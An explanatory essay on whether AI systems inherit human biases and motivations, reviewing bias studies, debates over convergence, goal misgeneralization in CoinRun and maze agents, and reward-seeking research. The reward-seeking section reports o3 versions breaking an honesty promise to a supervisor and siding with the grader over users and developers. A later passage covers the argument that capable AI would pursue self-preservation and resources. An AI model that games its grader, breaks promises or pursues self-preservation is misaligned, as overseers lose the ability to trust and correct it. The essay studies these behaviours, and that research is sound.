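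In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. They report that it did much better than earlier models, but that its accuracy at decoding messages still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more reasoning on unlikely answers. It seemed equally good at sorting words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when the task was made harder by using only words that began with *i*, it did better at alphabetical order, the more common task. The extra reasoning reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

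Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 or o1, so these accuracies don't show what AI can do now. Current models could still have the preference for likely text, but it may be hidden because the tasks have become too easy, as ordinary sorting was for o1. Testing whether it persists requires tasks hard enough that current models make mistakes.

A more direct approach is to measure a model's prior. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) asks small versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 to identify the shift used to encode a string of random letters. The string contains no message, so all 26 shifts are equally plausible, and any stable preference must come from the model. If researchers measured people's priors on the same task, they could compare the causes of a bias instead of guessing them from mistakes.

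### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, and fine-tuning adjusts it using examples such as instructions paired with good answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to find out which stage gives models their biases. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on both its own instruction data and the other's. They measured 32 biases, mostly by comparing answers to two versions of a question. In the anchoring test, for example, one version asked for an allocation of resources, and the other first asked whether the allocation would be more than 74%.

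The models' patterns of bias depended more on which pretrained model they came from than on the fine-tuning data. The researchers scored how well the models separated into groups, with 1 meaning perfect separation. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random grouping. Even the highest score is low, so the groups overlapped a lot. Versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, showed the same pattern.

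Some of the biases were the opposite of human ones. People tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. On one measure of this, where positive scores are humanlike, the standard fine-tuned version of T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo's scored −0.32. On a test of whether models overvalue outcomes that are certain, T5 scored 0.17 and OLMo −0.13. Both are networks trained on human text, so if that were enough to produce human biases, their biases should at least be in the same direction.

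OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in training text, so either difference could explain the results attributed to pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues say that pretraining the same model on different collections of text could isolate the effect of the text, but they considered this too expensive.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reached a different conclusion about omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. In 2025 they compared several language models with 285 Americans on realistic moral dilemmas and found a stronger omission bias in the models. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The human participants didn't show this bias. The researchers compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that both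 biases probably came from fine-tuning the models as chatbots.

The two findings are compatible. In Itzhak and colleagues' main comparison, the pretrained models' bias scores were mostly close to zero, and strong biases appeared only after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore bring out a bias whose direction depends partly on pretraining. The two groups also studied different biases, and fine-tuning a chatbot to be cautious could particularly encourage it to answer "no" and favor inaction.

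Omission bias shows why the size of a bias matters. If models had simply picked up the average person's attitude from text, their bias should be about as strong as people's. An amplified bias, along with one that people lack, suggests that the cause is at least partly different.

### Missing the middle of a long input

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document was near the beginning or the end and worst when it was in the middle. People who hear a list of words also remember the first and last ones best.

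People's better memory for the first and last words in a list is usually explained by their having more chance to rehearse the first words and still holding the last in short-term memory. In 2025, Xinyi Wu and colleagues offered a different explanation for language models, based on the layout of the network and involving no rehearsal. In most models, each piece of text can draw only on earlier pieces, so material at the beginning has more ways to influence the result. Common methods of encoding position also weaken the connection between pieces that are far apart, which favours material at the end.

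Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, also in 2025, looked for the cause in the tasks models perform on text. Some tasks require information from anywhere in the input, while others mostly need the latest part. The researchers trained small models from scratch on simple memory tasks with these two demands, and the models came to favour the beginning and end of the input. They linked the advantage for recent items to the demand for recent information, and the advantage for early items to the need to recall the whole list, along with the network's architecture.

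Both explanations may be partly right, but they justify different predictions. If the demands of the task cause the bias, people and models could share it for the same reason. If the layout causes it, the resemblance is superficial, and the same change should affect the bias differently in people and models. For example, reading a list more slowly gives people more time to rehearse and improves their memory for the early words, but a language model's input has no pauses to use.

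### Why matching behaviour doesn't identify the procedure

GPT-4's probability judgments share a pattern with people's. Ku and colleagues report that the model's repeated answers to the same question vary most when their average is in the middle of the scale and least when it is near 0 or 1. One explanation for the pattern in people is that they imagine a few cases and report the share in which the event happens. If they imagine ten cases and the true probability is *p*, the variance of their answers is *p*(1 − *p*)/10, which is 0.025 when *p* is 0.5 but 0.009 when *p* is 0.1.

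GPT-4 might do the same, but simpler explanations are possible. Answers near 0 have little room to vary on one side, so many procedures would produce this pattern. The model could also have learned from text how people talk about probabilities.

The same problem affects much larger claims about the mind. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) discuss the theory that human thought works by manipulating symbols according to rules, as algebra does. Its supporters pointed to people's ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce endless new sentences and learn from few examples. Neural networks without built-in symbolic rules now do all of these to a considerable extent, so the behaviour can't show that people use symbolic procedures.

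Griffiths and colleagues leave open the possibility that the networks have still learned something that amounts to following rules. They suggest that symbols may describe the problem that both people and networks solve, at Marr's computational level, while the algorithm is closer to a neural network's. But behaviour alone can't establish this either. They recommend looking inside the networks and comparing mistakes, response times and uncertainty as well as accuracy.

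Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues introduced in 2025, is an extreme case of matching behaviour. They fine-tuned a Llama language model on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment they tested, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than models psychologists had designed for the purpose. Its predictions also remained accurate after some changes to the stories and structure of the tasks.

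Critics doubted that this made Centaur a model of human thought. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall lists of up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu argued in *Centaur may have learned a shortcut that explains away psychological tasks* that a model can predict many choices without information about the task by using patterns in the participant's earlier choices. For example, someone who often repeats their last choice is easy to predict, whatever the experiment is about.

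Centaur's developers can reply that good predictions are useful even if the model's procedure differs from the human one. They used Centaur to find choices that an existing theory failed to predict, and so improved the theory. But this doesn't justify expecting Centaur to share a human bias that wasn't in its data. Recalling digits is a good test, because the limit on human memory comes from the procedure, and Centaur didn't have that limit. Griffiths and colleagues ask how far a match in behaviour requires a match in mechanism, and Centaur seems to have needed little similarity in mechanism to predict people's choices.

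### How to tell copying from convergence

Language models learn from text by people who anchor, avoid losses and judge arguments by their conclusions. So whenever a language model shows a human bias, the main alternative to convergence is that the model copied the bias from its training text. Removing articles about anchoring from that text wouldn't rule out copying, because anchoring also affects the estimates and prices in text that never mentions it.

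A better experiment would train the same small network from scratch on several artificial collections of text. In each, simulated writers would see an irrelevant number and then estimate some quantity. The collections would differ only in how that number affected the writers' estimates. The experiment would then test the networks on new quantities, allowing them different numbers of reasoning steps.

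| Writers' estimates | Prediction if the network copies | Prediction if stopping early causes anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Lean towards the number | Leans towards it | Leans towards it, but less with more steps |
| Ignore the number | No lean | Leans towards it, but less with more steps |
| Lean away from the number | Leans away from it | Leans away less than the writers do, especially with few steps |

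The middle row is the most informative, because a bias there can't have come from the writers. Adding steps also helps identify a bias's source. If each step halves the gap, going from two steps to four should reduce the remaining bias from 25% to about 6%, whereas a copied bias need not shrink at that rate. Researchers could run similar experiments on biases from good inference by changing the prior or the noise instead of the number of steps. Rideaux and Welchman did much the same when they reversed the link between speed and contrast. Their network was small enough to train ten times for each condition, so the expense that deterred Itzhak and colleagues need not be an obstacle with small models.

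A network could also share the human algorithm because it had copied biased writers. Imitating their procedure, including where they stop adjusting, may be the best way to predict what they write. The network's bias could then respond to extra steps much as theirs would. To detect this, researchers would have to look inside the network for an estimate that starts at the irrelevant number and moves away from it, then change that estimate partway through and see whether the answer changes as the adjustment theory predicts.

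## Which level must match for a human motivation to be expected in AI?

Unlike biases, which affect how a system judges things, motivations affect what it tries to bring about. Two systems can make all the same judgments about the world and still pursue opposite goals, so shared features and even shared judgments are not enough to predict motivations.

### An argument from convergence

In 2023 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) He asked readers to imagine picking a random plan from all those that would achieve some superhuman technical feat, with shorter plans more likely to be picked. He thought carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone. He also thought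 AI research was producing systems closer to these random plans than to the plans of a civilisation of brilliant people.

Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, replied that training doesn't pick networks at random, and that machine learning has "converged to very similar principles as the brain". He argued that brains and language models both get most of their abilities from learning to predict their surroundings, which for the models are text. A smaller amount of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, then directs those abilities toward useful ends. Pope doubted that a general intelligence could work in any fundamentally different way.

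From replies like this, one can build an argument that AI will have humanlike motivations:

1. Brains and AI systems learn in similar ways, mostly by prediction and partly from rewards.
2. Systems that learn in similar ways from similar data come to represent the world similarly.
3. Motivations come out of the same learning as those representations.
4. Therefore AI systems will have motivations like people's.

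Nobody in the discussion under Bensinger's essay defended the whole argument. Pope expected a full review to find evidence on both sides, with a small or moderate advantage for convergence, and called the implications for alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals people intend) "murky". He also thought language models, like people, use much the same machinery to represent themselves as to represent others, which might encourage something like empathy. But he thought this influence was very weak, since many people enjoy imagining their enemies in pain.

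Jacob Cannell claimed more similarity than Pope did. He wrote that language models acquire human biases and limitations and are "extremely human, not alien at all". His first reason was that physics leaves only a narrow set of efficient solutions, which would be a reason to expect convergence. His second was that language models train on the products of human brains, which is copying. However, he denied that similar representations are enough for alignment, because people have them too and are clearly not aligned with one another by default.

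A commenter, dxu, objected that Cannell's reasoning would also apply to a Solomonoff inductor, an imaginary predictor with unlimited computing power that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives simpler programs more weight. It could learn from the same data as a person, with a similar objective, but it would work nothing like a human mind. Cannell answered that it would be so accurate that it would recreate human brains inside itself. dxu replied that people don't represent one another by running exact simulations, and that a simulated person inside a system need not be the part that chooses the system's plans.

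dxu also wanted evidence about the concepts inside the two systems. Cannell pointed to more than a decade of such research, starting with sparse coding as an explanation of the primary visual cortex. dxu accepted that evolution seems to have arrived at sparse coding too, but didn't think that similar ways of encoding data imply similar concepts. The evidence on edge filters supports dxu here, since much the same first layer can serve networks with very different tasks.

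Cannell himself then gave the best counterexample to the full argument. AIXI is an imaginary agent that combines a Solomonoff inductor with a reward function. He noted that all AIXI agents have the same model of the world but can have different rewards, and might end up killing one another. He based his hope for alignment on copying, because human writing contains plans and value judgments that a language model can learn.

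### Three meanings of "goal"

The question is hard partly because "goal" can mean three things. The first is what Marr called the goal of a computation, which belongs to his computational level. The goal of a cash register's computation is to add prices, but the register doesn't try to get the total right. If a part fails, it prints wrong totals without correcting them. The second is a network's training objective. The third is a learned goal, an outcome that a trained system represents and selects its actions to bring about.

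The kind of motivation that helps predict what an AI will do is a learned goal. A network trained only for path integration has a training objective and a goal in Marr's sense, but it has no learned goal because it doesn't choose actions.

On the podcast AXRP, Pope said that GPT-4's goal is not to minimise prediction error, even though it was trained to do so. A chatbot that had learned that goal might steer conversations towards dull, repetitive text, because such text is easy to predict. Much the same is true of people. One commenter on Bensinger's essay said that the visual cortex gets excellent prediction scores, but that getting them isn't one of his central goals.

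Brains and language models may share the goal of prediction, but only as a training objective. This doesn't imply that they share a learned goal, or that either has prediction as a learned goal.

### Two agents with the same map

Suppose two agents, a moth and a woodlouse, live in the corridor from the discussion of grid cells, with positions numbered 0 to 11 and a lamp at position 11. They have identical grid cells, in one module of three and one of four, and identical planners, which predict where each possible step would lead and choose the step with the higher reward. The moth loses a point for each unit of distance from the lamp, while the woodlouse gains one. Both start at position 7.

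| | Step left, to position 6 | Step right, to position 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Active grid cells | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Distance from the lamp | 5 | 3 |
| Moth's reward | −5 | −3 |
| Woodlouse's reward | 5 | 3 |

The moth steps right and the woodlouse steps left. They keep going until they reach opposite ends of the corridor, although they agree about where they are, where the lamp is and what each step will do.

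A researcher could record every grid cell in both agents and trace every connection between those cells without finding a difference. Moving the moth's map and planner into the woodlouse would not change what the woodlouse does. The agents differ only in the sign of one number, a difference that would barely change an overall similarity score in a system with thousands of other units.

Pope might object that this example assumes its conclusion by keeping each agent's reward separate from its map. In the AXRP interview, he said he saw no particular reason to think that engineers could direct an intelligence towards an arbitrary goal, since goals, as far as they exist, are products of learning. In a trained network, the goal and the map could be mixed together. The woodlouse would spend most of its time at the dark end, so it might learn little about the area around the lamp. Real place cells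 cluster around rewards, so an animal's map probably carries some information about what matters to it.

This is a fair objection to treating the map and the goal as completely independent. It implies that differences between systems' representations might reveal a goal, but it gives no reason to infer a shared goal from features that almost all navigating systems have.

### Prediction errors and dopamine

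A stronger version of the argument from convergence starts with how brains and AI learn. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the system estimates a value *V* for each situation, which is how much reward it expects to follow. After each step it compares this estimate with what happened:

prediction error = *r* + γ*V*(next state) − *V*(current state)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system then adjusts its estimate for the current state to reduce the error.

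Suppose a monkey hears a tone at unpredictable times and gets a drop of juice a second later. The juice has a reward of 1, and γ is 1. At first the tone has a value of 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If each update adds half the error to the tone's value, that value rises to 0.5, then 0.75, and eventually gets close to 1. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The tone now produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, because nothing before it predicted the juice. If the tone sounds and no juice follows, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

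Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys behaved much like this. The neurons first responded to the juice and later to the signal that predicted it, and their activity dropped below normal when expected juice didn't arrive. Computer scientists had worked out the learning rule before anyone compared it with these recordings, so this is a better case for convergence than the grid-cell networks. The case is imperfect because the rule's inventors drew on psychologists' experiments with animals. The magazine Asterisk describes the match as close for some dopamine responses but not all.

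This is a similarity in the learning procedure. The formula doesn't specify what *r* rewards, so the moth and the woodlouse could both have learned by this rule. If the juice had a reward of −1, every value and error in the example would change sign, and the monkey would learn to dread the tone.

A small experiment shows how much can depend on the reward. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model 60 times, starting from the same weights and using the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model rated itself from 0 to 9, and that rating was its reward. In some runs it came to claim humanlike feelings, in others it expressed love for the universe or loyalty to a political party, and in one it praised its own answer. Zhong calls this a toy project, and what a model says about itself is weak evidence of a learned goal. Still,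 the runs produced different personalities even though they shared a learning rule, starting point and set of prompts.

Many language models don't use the formula above. The model in Zhong's experiment learned through GRPO, which compares the reward for each answer with the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. GRPO also rewards doing better than expected, but it doesn't estimate the value of each state along the way.

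### Where human rewards come from

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed a theory of what serves as *r* in people. According to Asterisk, he divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It starts with little useful knowledge, builds a model of the world, and makes plans. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. Squirrels and humans have similar learning subsystems, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception because their steering subsystems reward different things.

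The steering subsystem can't contain concepts such as "scientist" or "status", because people learn them, yet someone who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist feels shame. Byrnes explains this with circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. For example, a baby laughs when something seems slightly dangerous but is basically safe, such as tickling. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict this laughter could later respond to a joke, because the joke activates learned concepts with a similar mixture of threat and safety.

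Some evidence supports the division, though not all its details. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if most of the specific instructions that evolved were there. Researchers at Harvard found a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and increases social contact afterwards.

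If Byrnes is right, the features on which brains and networks converge most readily, such as edge filters and grid cells, belong to the learning subsystem, which is the wrong part of the brain to explain human motivations. His view also weakens Pope's argument that people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected don't acquire alien values despite a large change in architecture. The operation cuts connections within the learning subsystem, leaves the steering subsystem mostly intact, and usually takes place after the patient's values have formed.

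Pope's own view, shard theory, attributes more to learning. It holds that the genome specifies little of the cortex's detailed content, so genes can't directly give people values that involve learned concepts. Instead, rewards strengthen the thoughts and actions that led to them, producing a collection of desires that different situations activate. A child who gets sweets from a grandmother may come to want sweets in the kitchen and the grandmother's company in the garden, with no single aim behind both desires.

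Pope also thinks that human values lie partly in which plans come to mind. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building will think of calling the fire brigade, and is unlikely to think of an explosion that throws her body clear. A language model could acquire this tendency by copying human writing, since people mostly write about the first kind of plan.

In both shard theory and Byrnes's theory, the cortex learns and innate circuits supply rewards. They differ mainly in how much of human motivation those rewards determine. But even if shard theory is right, an AI that forms values the way humans do won't form the same values without similar rewards and experiences, including the social feedback that Pope says helps people decide which of their desires to endorse. Pope recommends that engineers try to reproduce the human process, because it may preserve aspects of human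 values nobody has thought to specify. He would have no reason to recommend this if training always produced humanlike values.

According to Asterisk, developers don't train today's language models the way Byrnes describes. Byrnes expects future AI to have something like a steering subsystem, but designers would have to choose what that subsystem rewards.

### When several goals fit the same rewards

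We can know what training rewarded without knowing what the system learned to pursue. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a simple example of what they called goal misgeneralization. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end of the level.

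"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same rewards in training, so the rewards couldn't favour one goal over the other. Something else must have determined which one the network learned, such as which was easier to learn. Training on some levels with the coin elsewhere made the mistake less common, because the two goals no longer always earned the same rewards.

This behaviour does not even establish that the network's goal was to reach the end. The network might have represented the end of the level and chosen actions to get there, or it might just have had a tendency to move right. Only the first would be a learned goal. Telling them apart requires evidence about what the network represents and how it uses those representations.

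Alexander Turner, Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked for such evidence in 2023, in another of Langosco's networks. The network moved a mouse through mazes to find cheese, which in training was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. In a middle layer, the researchers found 11 channels (each a set of units that covers the whole maze) that tracked the cheese's location.

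They then altered the activity in these channels as if the cheese were somewhere else, without moving the cheese itself, and the mouse often went to the new place. This worked better for some locations than others. They concluded that the network had several goals, which depended on the situation, and represented the cheese's location in several channels at once.

This is the right kind of evidence because it connects a representation of an outcome to the choice of actions. It also partly answers Pope's doubts about arbitrary goals. The network's goals were messier than the moth's single reward, but the researchers could redirect one of them without changing the rest of the network. Finding grid cells in the same network would help explain how the mouse knows where it is, but not why it goes to the cheese.

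### How rewards spread other traits

Language models begin reinforcement learning with many habits from human text, and training can strengthen some of them without rewarding them directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that an observer can see in the answers themselves, it says:

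change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, *s*)

Here *s* measures how much of the trait an answer has, and ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The covariance is the average of the product ω*s* minus the product of the averages of ω and *s*. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and an update makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely. If *s* is 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise, the covariance is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so agreement rises from 50% to 60%. This happens whether training rewards agreement itself or something that tends to occur with it.

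Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. With four options, such suggestions are right at least twice as often as random guesses, which probably explains why a model that is weak at arithmetic learns to rely on them.

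Nothing in the experiment requires a human desire to please, though the result looks like one. Someone who agrees with a friend to avoid giving offence would do so even if the friend were usually wrong, whereas someone who agrees because the friend is usually right would stop once the friend became unreliable. The model's training gave it only the second kind of reason to agree.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses similar ideas from population genetics to predict how a language model's behaviour will change during reinforcement learning, based on how common a behaviour is before training starts and how much the reward favours it. A related equation, with one constant fitted to a single training run, predicted how much each part of the reward would increase across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. The model has already copied much from people by the time reinforcement learning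 starts, so both copying and rewards affect the result. Neither copying nor rewards depend on whether the model's representations have converged with the brain's.

### Reward-seeking

Training can also teach a system to pursue the reward itself, or the approval of whatever assigns it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its answers, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developers do the same thing when the grader rewards what the developers want.

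The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader by training two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. They used training rather than a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test.

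They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its work only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a separate set of 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers as training went on. Their choices between other authorities changed much less, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority generally.

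Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a version of it trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86.

These tests change a model's belief and measure the effect on its behaviour, which is much better evidence of its aims than its own description of them. But they don't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least as plausible as wanting reward. As in the coin example, different goals could fit the same training.

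Reward-seeking also doesn't always appear. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 differs from the original model in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

Researchers are trying to predict when training will produce such motivations. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader rewards can help with almost any task, while a habit that suits one task earns rewards only there.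 In the toy model, reward-seeking can prevail even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough.

People also learn to please examiners, so humans and AI could share this motivation. If they do, it would be because both have learned from rewards that depend on someone's judgment. A researcher could predict the motivation from the rewards and the variety of tasks, without knowing whether the AI has any brainlike features.

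### What competence implies

Some conclusions about a capable AI don't depend on its being like humans. *General agents need world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. The proof shows how to recover that model from the agent's choices.

Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and an agent has to choose one of two goals, betting that the door will open either at most *k* times in ten pushes or more than *k* times. A competent agent will choose the more likely outcome. It should bet on "more" when *k* is 6, because that has a probability of about 65%, and on "at most" when *k* is 7, because that has a probability of about 62%. We can tell from where it switches that the agent has information about how often the door opens, and using more pushes gives a more precise estimate.

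The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, and it doesn't apply to agents that only need to plan one step ahead. But something similar has been found in less idealized settings. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to find food and survive in simulated landscapes. The agents learned to remember food patches and to plan implicitly, as insects and rodents do when foraging, although nobody had built in a planner.

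A world model doesn't determine what an agent wants. The moth and the woodlouse, for example, would both pass the test with the door. In the theorem, somebody else gives the agent its goals, and its competence is its ability to pursue many different ones.

Competence may also make some subgoals likely. If the moth and the woodlouse both ran on batteries, both would benefit from charging before setting off in opposite directions. Arguments that advanced AI will try to preserve itself or gain resources often rely on this reasoning. One commenter agreed with dxu and suggested that Bensinger should too, since such subgoals are useful even to systems with very unhumanlike aims.

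However, a useful subgoal differs from the human motivation it resembles. People fear death partly because evolution gave them pain and fear, and they may still fear it after their work is finished. An agent that charges its battery only to reach the lamp has no reason to keep charging once it no longer needs to move. It might not charge at all if its task is too short to justify the detour.

### What a claim about motivation requires

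Under the transfer condition, the likeness that matters again depends on what explains the motivation in people, as it did for biases.

| Human motivation | Likely explanation | What an AI would need for convergence to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Innate rewards that depend on the body's need for food | Rewards that depend on a similar need |
| Loneliness | Innate circuits that make isolation unpleasant | Rewards that make company valuable for its own sake |
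| Pleasing an examiner | Experience of rewards that depend on someone's judgment | Similar experience, and a way to represent what the judge wants |
| Staying alive | Fear and pain, as well as usefulness for other goals | For the fear, similar innate rewards; for the usefulness, a goal that takes time to achieve |

A claim that an AI already has a motivation is mainly a claim at the algorithmic level. It requires evidence that the system represents some outcome and that this representation affects which actions it chooses. The best evidence comes from changing the representation, or the system's beliefs about how to achieve the outcome, and checking whether its actions change to match. Researchers also need to test the system in situations where rival goals would lead to different actions, as they did by moving the coin. To call the motivation humanlike, they would need to show that it responds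 to changes as a person's would. For example, a model that agrees with people because they are usually right wouldn't count as having a humanlike desire to please.

To predict a motivation before anyone has looked for it, we need facts about how the system learned. The computational-level facts are what the training rewarded, in which situations, and which other goals would have earned the same rewards. The rest concern what the system started with, such as habits it copied from text, and which of the possible goals its learning procedure produces most easily. Knowing that a human and an AI share a map, a planner and even a learning rule isn't enough, because they could still have opposite motivations.

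The implementation level matters less, because a reward doesn't have to come from a hypothalamus. It matters most for motivations such as hunger, where the reward in people depends on the state of the body. Engineers could give a robot a reward that rises and falls with its battery, and the robot might then learn to seek electricity much as animals seek food. But the resemblance would come from the engineers' choice of reward, and nobody could have predicted it from edge filters or grid cells in the robot's network.
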